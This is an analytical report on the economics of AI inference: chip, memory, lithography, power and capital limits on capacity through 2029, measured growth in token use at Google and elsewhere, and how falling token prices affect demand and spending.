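A forecast of AI use should be based on the price of fixed tasks. An insurer has similar claims to process each year, and it will give them to AI once the price per claim falls below what the work is worth. The price of the hardest task AI can do can't show when that will happen, because that task changes each year and usually gets longer.

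The high cost of new capabilities mainly delays their use. If a task costs ten times what it is worth when a model can first complete it, and that cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the task becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. A forecaster who assumes that customers will adopt every capability at launch will predict that use too early.

But cheaper tasks don't necessarily lead to more token use. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the same spending would buy three times as much work in December as in April, but only about a third as many tokens. Customers would have to run nearly nine times as many tasks to use the same number of tokens. A forecast of token use therefore also needs an estimate of tokens per task, which may fall over time for a fixed task.

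## How much inference hardware there can be by 2029

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 of the newer GB300. By the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, these racks could together produce from 500 million output tokens a second with very long requests to 20 billion with short ones. That is between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens a month for each person on Earth.

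For a fixed model and context length, Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow 3.4 times a year. The combined arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips is growing at that rate, and their combined memory speed is growing 4.1 times a year. At 3.4 times a year, capacity would grow 39-fold in three years (1.6 orders of magnitude) and 134-fold in four (2.1 orders of magnitude).

Capacity may be growing a little more slowly than 3.4-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Buyers need months to install chips, so perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026. After four years of tripling, capacity would be 40 per cent smaller than at the 3.4-fold rate.

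### Where the growth comes from

Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers. Threefold growth in computing power is roughly the product of three yearly factors:

- Better chips do 1.4 times as much computing per wafer.
- New factories make 1.2 times as many advanced wafers.
- AI's share of those wafers grows 1.8 times, at the expense of phones, PCs and other products.

The largest of these factors, growth in AI's share, must end because the share can't exceed 100 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and the main AI chip designers are all moving to its 3-nanometre process, N3. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI will take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. That would multiply AI's share by about 1.4 in 2027 and leave room for only another 16 per cent of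 growth in total. Once the share stops growing, the other factors would multiply the computing power of each year's new chips by about 1.7 a year (1.4 × 1.2).

AI could still take more wafers from other processes. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 per cent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers for their AI chips in 2025. If that share grew 1.8 times a year, it would reach 70 per cent in 2028 and its limit during 2029. But chips made on the older processes do less computing per wafer, so designers would lose some of the gain from better chips. Growth of 1.8 times a year probably ends some time between the end of 2027 and 2029.

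Phones are the largest remaining source of N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Epoch AI counts each chip as 2.3 H100s, so these would equal about 3.5 million H100s, or a sixth of all the AI computing capacity companies had bought by the end of 2025. That would supply a few months of growth at the current rate.

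### Factories and lithography machines

TSMC can't quickly make more N3 wafers because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for two years.

The factor of 1.2 for new factories may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose 30 per cent in a year, from about 837,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to 1,085,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some of that growth may have come from lines that had been partly idle. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, cites reports that TSMC's advanced lines had sometimes run at 70 per cent of capacity. Now that its 3-nanometre (N3) lines are full, TSMC has to put up buildings and install machines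 to make more N3 wafers.

The most important of those machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest details on a chip. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent in 2028, which would raise yearly capacity to about 85 and then 110. Earlier in the year it had planned for 60 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, according to Daily Sabah's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast on growing AI chip demand*.

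Demand has grown faster than these plans. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reports that customers have already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML said in October that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year, and that it was looking for ways to add more than 30 per cent in 2028. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

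If ASML sells 30 per cent more machines, wafer output grows by less than 30 per cent, because the new machines join a large number already in use. For example, if chipmakers had 400 machines at the end of 2026, adding 85 would raise the total by 21 per cent, and then adding 110 would raise that new total by 23 per cent. Memory makers also buy some of these machines. ASML sells upgrades that get more wafers out of existing machines, so output can grow somewhat faster than the number of machines. Even so, lithography will probably keep the factor for new factories from going far above 1.3 before 2029.

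### Memory and packaging

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The four big AI chip designers used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron have said the broader memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV lithography machines.

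Memory makers can switch wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and the newest generation takes nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, the ordinary memory no longer needed would equal nearly 80 per cent of 2026's demand for HBM. The same wafers would make only 20 to 27 per cent more HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer sales to fall by 10 to 15 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall would free enough wafers for about 8 to 11 per cent more HBM.

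Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM now, because the price of ordinary memory has risen so much that it earns them about as much or more. AI companies will therefore probably have to pay more to get extra supply. The same supply of HBM will also go into fewer chips, because each new chip needs more than the last. Nvidia's Rubin has 50 per cent more than the original Blackwell chips, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin.

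The HBM shortage matters especially for inference because chips spend most of decode fetching data from memory. Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.4 times a year assumes that memory speed will keep growing faster than arithmetic speed. If the shortage makes memory speed grow more slowly instead, memory will limit inference capacity, and the count in H100 equivalents will overstate that capacity.

Packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then roughly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC now plans its packaging around the number of N3 wafers it can make, and that customers can also turn to Amkor, ASE or Intel. Packaging capacity is easier to expand than wafer or memory production, so it's unlikely to limit supply in 2029.

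### Electricity

Chips equal to 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17-fold. Its computing per watt therefore rose about 33% a year.

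If that continues, computing that grows 3.4 times a year will need about 2.6 times as much power each year. The power needed for AI chips would rise from 10 gigawatts to over 400 gigawatts by the end of 2029, about 30 per cent of the generating capacity that Dean projected for the United States in 2027.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects far slower growth. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, equivalent to an extra 44 gigawatts running around the clock. Added to the original 10 gigawatts,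 and with four years of improvement in computing per watt, that would support about 17 times as much computing as at the end of 2025, or about a doubling each year.

The IEA blames delays to data centres' grid connections and shortages of memory, packaging and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers won't build all of them.

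The IEA's projection may be too low, because it is based on governments' stated policies and AI companies plan to grow much faster. Epoch AI reports that some analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Together, they would then use about as much power as 15 million H100s. OpenAI expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, and Dean forecast that AI as a whole would need about 60 gigawatts by the end of that year. But even three times the power in the IEA's projection would fall well short of 400 gigawatts.

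### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so growth in computing power depends heavily on their budgets. In May, Epoch AI estimated that total investment in AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is nearly 1 per cent of world output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

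These companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Each dollar also buys about 30 per cent more computing power each year, so their purchases of computing power should grow about 2.2-fold a year. In the forecast mentioned earlier, Goldman Sachs expects capital spending by the largest American cloud companies to rise by only 38 per cent in 2027. Their purchases of computing power would then grow about 1.8-fold that year.

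To keep purchases growing 3.4-fold a year, companies would have to spend about 2.6 times as much each year as the year before. Annual spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $18 trillion in 2029. If computing per dollar improved by 49 per cent a year, the faster rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, spending would still reach $12 trillion, about a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that spending could keep more than doubling each year only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. AI might do that eventually, but companies would need the money for 2029's chips by about 2028.

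### How much a slowdown would matter

Dean's forecast was more cautious from the start. In April 2025, Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as many. Dean thought packaging and memory would limit production until the end of 2027, while advanced wafers remained plentiful. After that, wafers would become scarce, and growth in chip production would slow to 1.25 times a year.

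Dean forecast 18 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million. But Dean started from a larger stock in 2024, so the stock grew faster during 2025 than forecast. N3 wafers also became scarce about two years sooner than Dean expected. The long-run growth rates agree much better. Dean's figures for the years after 2027 imply that the computing power of new chips will grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.35 × 1.25), the same rate as when AI can take no more wafers from other products.

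Growth could slow even if factories kept expanding, because spending might level off. If investors stopped increasing their budgets after 2028, annual purchases of computing power would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 a year. Nvidia and other chip sellers might then accept lower margins, which would give buyers a one-time increase in computing power per dollar.

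When growth in production slows, growth in the total stock slows more gradually. Companies bought about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025. If purchases triple in 2026 and again in 2027, then grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, the stock would rise from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 60 million in 2026, 180 million in 2027, about 380 million in 2028 and about 730 million in 2029, ignoring chips that companies retire. The stock would still double in 2028 and nearly double in 2029 because each year's purchases would be so large compared with everything bought before. By the end of 2029 it would have grown 37-fold, compared with 134-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

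### The share of chips that run models

Inference competes with training and research for the same chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used more of its computing power for research than for inference in 2024, and divided it about evenly between them in 2025. Little is known about other companies. The two uses also overlap, because developers run models to generate training data and to help with research, which is technically inference but brings in no revenue. Dean expected the leading company to use only about a fifth of its computing power to serve customers in 2027, and about as much to generate training data.

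A company that uses half its chips for inference can at most double its inference by moving chips from research. Spread over three years, that is growth of 1.26 times a year, after which there are no more chips to move. To double it, the company would also have to stop training new models, so its rivals would soon have better ones. A more realistic move from 50 to 75 per cent would multiply inference by 1.5.

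Leading AI companies can also take chips from the rest of the world. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together had 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 38 per cent of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide. If all five used half of their chips for inference, as OpenAI did, this inference took up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Without new chips, it could grow about fivefold at most, and only if everyone gave up every other use of AI chips, including training models and choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

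The leading companies' inference could grow faster than the world's stock of chips for several years. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than the total.

### Could the chips process 10 sextillion tokens a year?

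Gartner's estimate of what investors need, 10 sextillion tokens a year, is about 317 trillion tokens a second, counting both input and output. Counted the same way, Epoch AI's figure for short requests on GB200 and GB300 racks is 180 billion tokens a second. Those racks made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so all chips together could have processed about 450 billion tokens a second.

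If capacity grows 3.4 times a year, it will reach 17.7 trillion tokens a second at the end of 2028 and 60 trillion at the end of 2029. Even if every AI chip in the world ran only inference, capacity would fall short by a factor of 18 in 2028 and 5 in 2029. If half of the chips ran inference, the factors would be 36 and 11.

The table shows what slower growth would do to the result for 2029, again with every chip running models.

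| Growth after 2025 | Growth in capacity over four years | Tokens per second at the end of 2029 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times a year | 134 times | 60 trillion | 5 times |
| Chip purchases triple for three years, then grow 1.7 times | 58 times | 26 trillion | 12 times |
| Chip purchases triple for two years, then grow 1.7 times a year | 37 times | 16 trillion | 19 times |
| 2.25 times a year (Dean's rate to 2027) | 26 times | 12 trillion | 27 times |
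| AI's electricity use grows as the IEA projects | 17 times | 8 trillion | 42 times |

The middle rows are more likely than the first, because limits on wafers, power and money all suggest that growth will slow before the end of 2029.

Longer contexts increase the shortfall. For requests with 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, all chips together could have processed only about 160 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. If capacity grew 3.4 times a year, it would be too small by a factor of 50 at the end of 2028 and 15 at the end of 2029. Epoch AI's figures leave out caching, which would reduce the shortfall.

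Smaller models could close the gap entirely. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights for each token. If the computing needed per token falls in proportion to the number of weights used, models would need to average about 6 billion at the end of 2029 with computing capacity growing 3.4 times a year, or under 2 billion if purchases slowed after 2027. If better algorithms keep cutting the cost of a given benchmark score about threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the best open models, developers could match today's quality with far less computing by 2029. But customers have so far spent much of such savings on better models, and the average model would shrink this much only if they stopped.

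The test's other assumptions favor Gartner's figure. It assumes that older chips serve a large model as efficiently per operation as the latest racks, and that every chip is installed and busy all the time. It also uses Epoch AI's high estimate of what each rack can produce. At the throughput SemiAnalysis measured, the shortfall at the end of 2029 would be more than 50-fold even with the fastest growth in the table.

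Current use also suggests that real capacity is much lower. The 300 trillion tokens a day that Gartner counted in July 2026 equal 3.5 billion a second, less than 1 per cent of what the test assumes the chips of late 2025 could handle. Yet chips are so scarce that rental prices have risen. Training and other uses of AI explain part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from larger models, longer contexts, faster service and idle time. If the world kept using its chips the same way, growth of 3.4 times a year would raise the token count about 70-fold between July 2026 and the end of 2029. To reach 10 sextillion a year, companies would have to get over a thousand times as many tokens from the average chip as they do now.

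## How fast token use is growing

The best public record of token use comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regularly announces a monthly total for all the company's products. A 100,000-fold increase in three years requires 46-fold growth each year. Google's total rose about 50-fold in the year to spring 2025 and about 7-fold in the following year.

### Google's monthly totals

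In *Google I/O 2025*, Pichai (2025) said that Google was processing over 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. In October, Pichai (2025) said the monthly total was over 1.3 quadrillion, up from 980 trillion in July. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) said it had passed 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* gives approximate figures for some months in between, from a Google chart.

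| Month | Tokens per month | Growth since the row above | Growth if that pace lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | |
| December 2024 | 90 trillion | 9.3 times in 8 months | 28 times |
| April 2025 | 480 trillion | 5.3 times in 4 months | 150 times |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 2 times in 3 months | 17 times |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 1.3 times in 3 months | 3 times |
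| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 2.5 times in 7 months | 4.7 times |

Much of the growth came in one burst. Monthly use tripled between February and April 2025, which Interconnects attributes partly to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in late March. Monthly use doubled again by July, which inflates the 7-fold figure for the second year. From July 2025 to May 2026, it grew about 4-fold a year.

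Over the two years, Google's total rose 330-fold, or about 18-fold a year. At that rate, it would just reach a 100,000-fold increase in four years, but only if bursts like the one in early 2025 kept happening.

More recent figures cover only Google's API. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the API processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 4.6-fold from 7 billion a year earlier. The API accounted for about a quarter of Google's tokens in both October 2025 and May 2026. If its share hasn't changed since, Google was processing about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month by late October.

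Google's token use might have grown faster with more chips. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) described the company as "supply constrained". A token count measures what a company processed, which can be less than its customers wanted.

### The rest of the market

Microsoft's token count rose 5-fold in the same year that Google's rose 50-fold, reaching 100 trillion in the first quarter of 2025, according to a company statement quoted by Tunguz. Half of those tokens came in March, so Microsoft's growth was also speeding up.

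The marketplace OpenRouter grew from handling about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*. *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts* (Kindig, 2026) reports that its weekly volume then rose from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in the six months to May 2026, a pace of 25-fold a year. But OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the world's tokens, and it can grow by attracting developers who used to buy directly from AI companies.

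China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, about 1,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026). That is 16-fold growth a year if measured from January 2024, and faster if measured from later that year. The implied starting level was only about 140 billion tokens a day, less than half of what Google alone processed in spring 2024.

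| Count | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | April 2024 to April 2025 | 50 times |
| Google, all products | Year to May 2026 | 7 times |
| Google, API only | October 2025 to October 2026 | 4.6 times |
| Microsoft | Year to March 2025 | 5 times |
| OpenRouter | Six months to May 2026 | 25 times |
| China | 2024 to July 2026 | at least 16 times |
| World (Exponential View) | Year to early 2026 | about 10 times |

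The last row comes from the newsletter Exponential View, whose estimates Epoch AI cites. The newsletter put the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. Kindig's estimate for July is 370 trillion a day and Gartner's is 300 trillion.

Gartner's total of 300 trillion tokens a day looks too low. China's 140 trillion and Google's 107 trillion add up to 247 trillion. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing another 40 trillion a day by mid-July, according to Kindig. That leaves 13 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and everyone else, although OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. China may also use more than Hale reports, since an article on the Chinese news site TMTPost suggests over 200 trillion a day. Some tokens are counted twice, such as when a developer buys access to a Google model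 through OpenRouter, but OpenRouter is too small for that to explain much of the gap.

The higher current token use is, the harder a 100,000-fold increase is to achieve, but a fixed target takes less growth to reach. Going from Exponential View's total to the 10 sextillion tokens a year in Gartner's estimate would take a 62,500-fold increase.

### What the counts include

Most of the tokens in these totals are input. Google processed about 1.2 billion tokens a second in May. Epoch AI calculates that only about 130 million of those were output, assuming eight input tokens for every output token.

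Requests have also become longer. Kindig reports that the average request on OpenRouter had four times as much input in 2025 as in early 2024, and that the average answer was three times as long. A customer who sent the same number of requests would have used nearly four times as many tokens. For agents, much of the extra input is cached text.

Google's count also includes AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results without users requesting them. They had 1.5 billion monthly users in May 2025 and 2.5 billion a year later. Google can raise its token count by showing summaries for more searches, whether or not anyone reads them. Its own employees also add to the growth. Their use of its AI coding tools rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to over 3 trillion in May, about 3 per cent of the company's total.

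These figures count every token equally, whatever the size of the model, even if a small model needs only a tenth of the arithmetic per token that Kimi K2.6 does. Epoch AI warns that small models may account for much of the recent growth. That would help explain how the world's token count could grow tenfold a year while its computing capacity grew only about 3.4-fold.

Some token use may have little purpose beyond raising the count. TMTPost's *AI账单暴涨，实际效益难言* (roughly, "AI bills soar, but the benefits are hard to pin down") describes "token inflation" at large technology companies. According to the article, the most popular break-room question at these companies in the first half of 2026 was how many tokens a colleague had used that day. If managers treat heavy use as a sign of productivity, employees have a reason to run agents on jobs that don't need them. A company can quickly stop this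 kind of use by tightening its budget.

Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens within three weeks of its launch in November 2026, but EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how much customers paid.

### Jensen Huang's million-fold increase

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, described far greater growth than these counts show. In *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote with Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the computing needed for each piece of work had risen about 10,000-fold in two years and that usage had "probably" risen 100-fold. Multiplying the two gives a million-fold increase in demand for computing. Huang presented this as a belief, not a measurement, adding, "It is the feeling that we all have."

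A million-fold increase in two years is 1,000-fold a year, about 20 times the rate that a 100,000-fold increase in three years requires. Actual computing can't have grown that much. The world's AI hardware grew only about tenfold in two years, so each chip would have had to do 100,000 times as much computing as before.

"Demand" could instead mean what customers would buy at current prices if there were enough chips. Customers want more than they can get, but nothing suggests they want 100,000 times more. The rent for an H100 rose 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. If customers wanted 100,000 times more than they could get, they would probably have bid the rent up much further.

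Huang was most likely comparing a simple chatbot answer with a long job for an agent. He introduced the claim by describing how AI had moved from ChatGPT to reasoning models and then to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For that comparison, 10,000 times may be reasonable, although published multiples are lower. Kindig cites up to 15 times as many tokens for multi-agent systems as for a chatbot, and 1,000 times as many for coding agents as for chats about code.

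But multiplying the two factors is valid only if every use of AI became 10,000 times more demanding. If usage rose 100-fold and 1 per cent of requests now take 10,000 times as much computing as before, while the rest are unchanged, the average request takes about 101 times as much and total demand has risen about 10,000-fold. If only one request in 10,000 is that demanding, the average doubles and total demand rises 200-fold.

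Google's record is closer to the lower result. Its token count rose 330-fold in two years, so if usage rose 100-fold, the average use took 3.3 times as many tokens. Requests on OpenRouter grew longer by about the same factor. Larger models could have increased the computing per token, but Huang said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was only a little larger than its predecessors.

Nvidia also had a financial interest in the claim, because it sells the chips. Right after making it, Huang said that Nvidia expected at least $1 trillion of orders for its two newest generations of chips through 2027. A year earlier, the figure had been $500 billion through 2026.

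### Who could use that many tokens?

People can't read many more tokens than AI already processes. Gartner's 300 trillion tokens a day is about 36,000 for each person on Earth, or 27,000 words, which would take a little under two hours to read at 250 words a minute. If token use grew ninefold, each person's share would take every waking hour to read. Further growth has to come mostly from text, images and other data that no person looks at.

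Software engineers are the heaviest users today. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. There are about 30 million software engineers, and about 47 per cent of them used AI every day in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated that if those 14 million each used as many tokens as Meta's employees, they would use about 330 trillion a day, slightly more than Gartner's total for the whole world.

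Apple's limit of $300 a day allows much more. By Epoch AI's assumptions, that buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, along with 25 times as many input tokens. If all 14 million engineers spent that much, they would use about 9 quadrillion tokens a day, 30 times the current world total, and spend over $1 trillion a year, counting only working days. To raise the world's use 100,000-fold, all 30 million engineers would each have to use a trillion tokens a day.

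Always-on agents could use more tokens, because they don't need anyone at a keyboard. In 2026, Google launched Gemini Spark, a consumer agent that works in the background around the clock. If an agent wrote 35 tokens a second continuously and read 25 tokens for each one written, it would process about 79 million tokens a day. If each of the Gemini app's billion users ran one, the world's token use would rise about 260-fold. One for every person on Earth would raise it about 2,200-fold. Reaching 10 sextillion tokens a year would take about 350 billion such agents, or around 40 per person.

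Few people could afford that at today's prices. At 68 cents per million tokens, the average that Ramp's business customers paid in September, an agent running nonstop would cost $53 a day, or about $19,500 a year. At the $0.0002 per million that Gartner's estimate implies, it would cost less than 2 cents a day. Most always-on agents would be idle much of the time, so their actual costs would be lower.

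Human attention doesn't limit token use in video and robotics either. If a model turned each second of video into 250 tokens, a billion cameras running all day would use about 70 times as many tokens as the world does now. A 100,000-fold increase would take more than a trillion cameras, and many of them would probably process their video on their own chips.

Companies' budgets are a more immediate limit. Pichai said in May 2026 that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. In July he said that Google Cloud's existing customers were exceeding their spending commitments by more than 50 per cent. Both statements show strong demand, but a company that spends a year's budget in five months has to find more money, switch to cheaper models or use fewer tokens. Google suggested moving work to its cheaper Flash model.

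Agents also have to be worth their cost. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) modelled one case in which an AI agent that talked to callers in real time cost more than a human employee. Coding suits agents better because they can work on their own and return a result.

### Other forecasts

Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion a month. Its analysts simulated common jobs for agents, such as booking travel and handling calls to a call centre, and counted the tokens. They found that an agent could use 10, 20 or 50 times as much processing as a simple chatbot request. They expect consumers to adopt agents faster than businesses, which have to test them and fit them into existing software and rules. In their forecast, 12 per cent of knowledge workers use agents in 2030 and 37 per cent in 2040.

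The forecast is probably too low. It implies about 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, but Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion in May, and Gartner's estimate for the world comes to 9 quadrillion. Reaching 120 quadrillion a month from Gartner's level would take only a 13-fold increase. If token use grew 7-fold a year, as Google's did in the year to May, the world would reach that level by the end of 2027.

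The shift to agents may also have gone further than Goldman Sachs assumed. According to Kindig, the bank expects agents to use 101 of the 120 quadrillion tokens in 2030, or 84 per cent. Duprey (2026), in *Rise of the Machines*, says agents already use five times as many tokens as humans, which would be 83 per cent of the total. If that holds across the market, most of the one-off increase from replacing chats with agents has already happened, and further growth has to come from agents doing more or longer jobs.

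Goldman Sachs also expects growth to slow. It forecasts a 55-fold increase by 2040, according to Wccftech's *Goldman Sachs Bets Big On Agentic AI Boom By 2040*. If both forecasts start from the same level, token use would do little more than double during the 2030s.

The memory maker Sandisk has a higher forecast. Amir (2026) reports in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* that the company expects global token use to grow from 5 billion tokens a second to 317 billion by 2030. Sandisk would benefit from a boom in AI data centres, but it still forecasts only a 63-fold increase, to a thousandth of the 317 trillion tokens a second that Gartner's estimate requires.

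Past forecasts give a good reason to expect more than either company does, since Kindig lists several that were far too low. In 2023 Tirias Research expected the world to produce 20 trillion tokens a year by the end of 2024, and later estimated that the true figure was 667 trillion. Its mid-2025 forecast for 2030 was 76.9 quadrillion a year, which the world had passed by July 2026. Dell, which sells AI servers, raised its forecast for 2028 from 1 quadrillion tokens a year to 57 quadrillion. Its chief operating officer, Jeffery Clarke, said of the new figure, "I'm sure we're wrong." Kindig already estimates 135 quadrillion for 2026.

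Companies have underestimated their own growth too. Anthropic planned to grow tenfold in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual pace in the first quarter, roughly tripling in three months.

Dell's original forecast was too low by a factor of at least 135. If Goldman Sachs's forecast of 24-fold growth by 2030 were also too low by a factor of 135, token use would grow about 3,200-fold, roughly a thirtieth of a 100,000-fold increase.

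## What falling prices do to spending, profits and access

Cheaper tokens explain part of the growth in token use, and AI investors often describe the effect with an argument about coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England was burning far more coal because James Watt's efficient steam engine had made steam power affordable for industries that had never used it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the argument to DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025, which made jobs such as bulk document processing and real-time translation worth doing.

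People nearly always use more of something when it gets cheaper. Jevons made the stronger claim that total coal use rises when engines become more efficient. If an engine needs half as much coal for the same work, that happens only if people want more than twice as much work. The equivalent for AI is that customers spend more on tokens in total even though each token costs less.

### How strongly use would have to respond

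Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) derives the link with spending. If customers buy D tokens and the elasticity is ε, then:

change in spending per unit change in price = D × (1 − ε)

When the price elasticity of demand (ε, expressed as a positive number) is above 1, spending rises as the price falls. When ε is below 1, a price cut still increases use but reduces spending.

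If the elasticity ε stays constant, dividing the price by k multiplies use by k to the power of ε. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price would raise use by 41 per cent and cut spending by 29 per cent. At 1, use would double and spending would stay the same. At 2, use would quadruple and spending would double.

The table applies this to three of the price declines described earlier: Appenzeller's tenfold a year, Ramp's average, and Zhu's replaced estimate.

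| Fall in price over three years | Growth in use at an elasticity of 1.1 | Elasticity needed for 100,000 times the use | Growth in spending if use rose 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2,000 times | 1.67 | 100 times |
| 25 times | 34 times | 3.6 | 4,000 times |
| 9 times | 11 times | 5.2 | 11,000 times |

The last column rules out the two slower declines. Even by Gartner's narrow count, customers are spending $32.6 billion on AI models this year. Spending 4,000 times that would come to $130 trillion, more than the world's annual output. A hundredfold increase would bring spending to about $3.3 trillion, an enormous but not impossible amount. A 100,000-fold rise in token use therefore needs a very large fall in price, whatever the elasticity.

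Gartner's combination of tokens and revenue is hard to reach mainly because the price would have to fall from 68 cents to $0.0002 per million tokens. If it did, an elasticity of only 1.3 to 1.4 would be enough for use to rise 50,000 to 100,000 times.

### Ramp's figures for use and spending

*Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that among businesses tracked by Ramp, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold while the average price fell 43 per cent, apparently over the year to November. These figures can't all describe the same purchases, because 11.1 times the use at a 43 per cent lower price would raise spending 6.3-fold. For spending to rise only 4.7-fold, the price must have fallen 58 per cent.

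All three figures come from firms that use a Ramp product for managing token spending. The product imports usage and billing data from AI providers. The price covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, while the totals cover every provider, but this difference can't explain much of the gap because the two companies supply about 97 per cent of the tokens.

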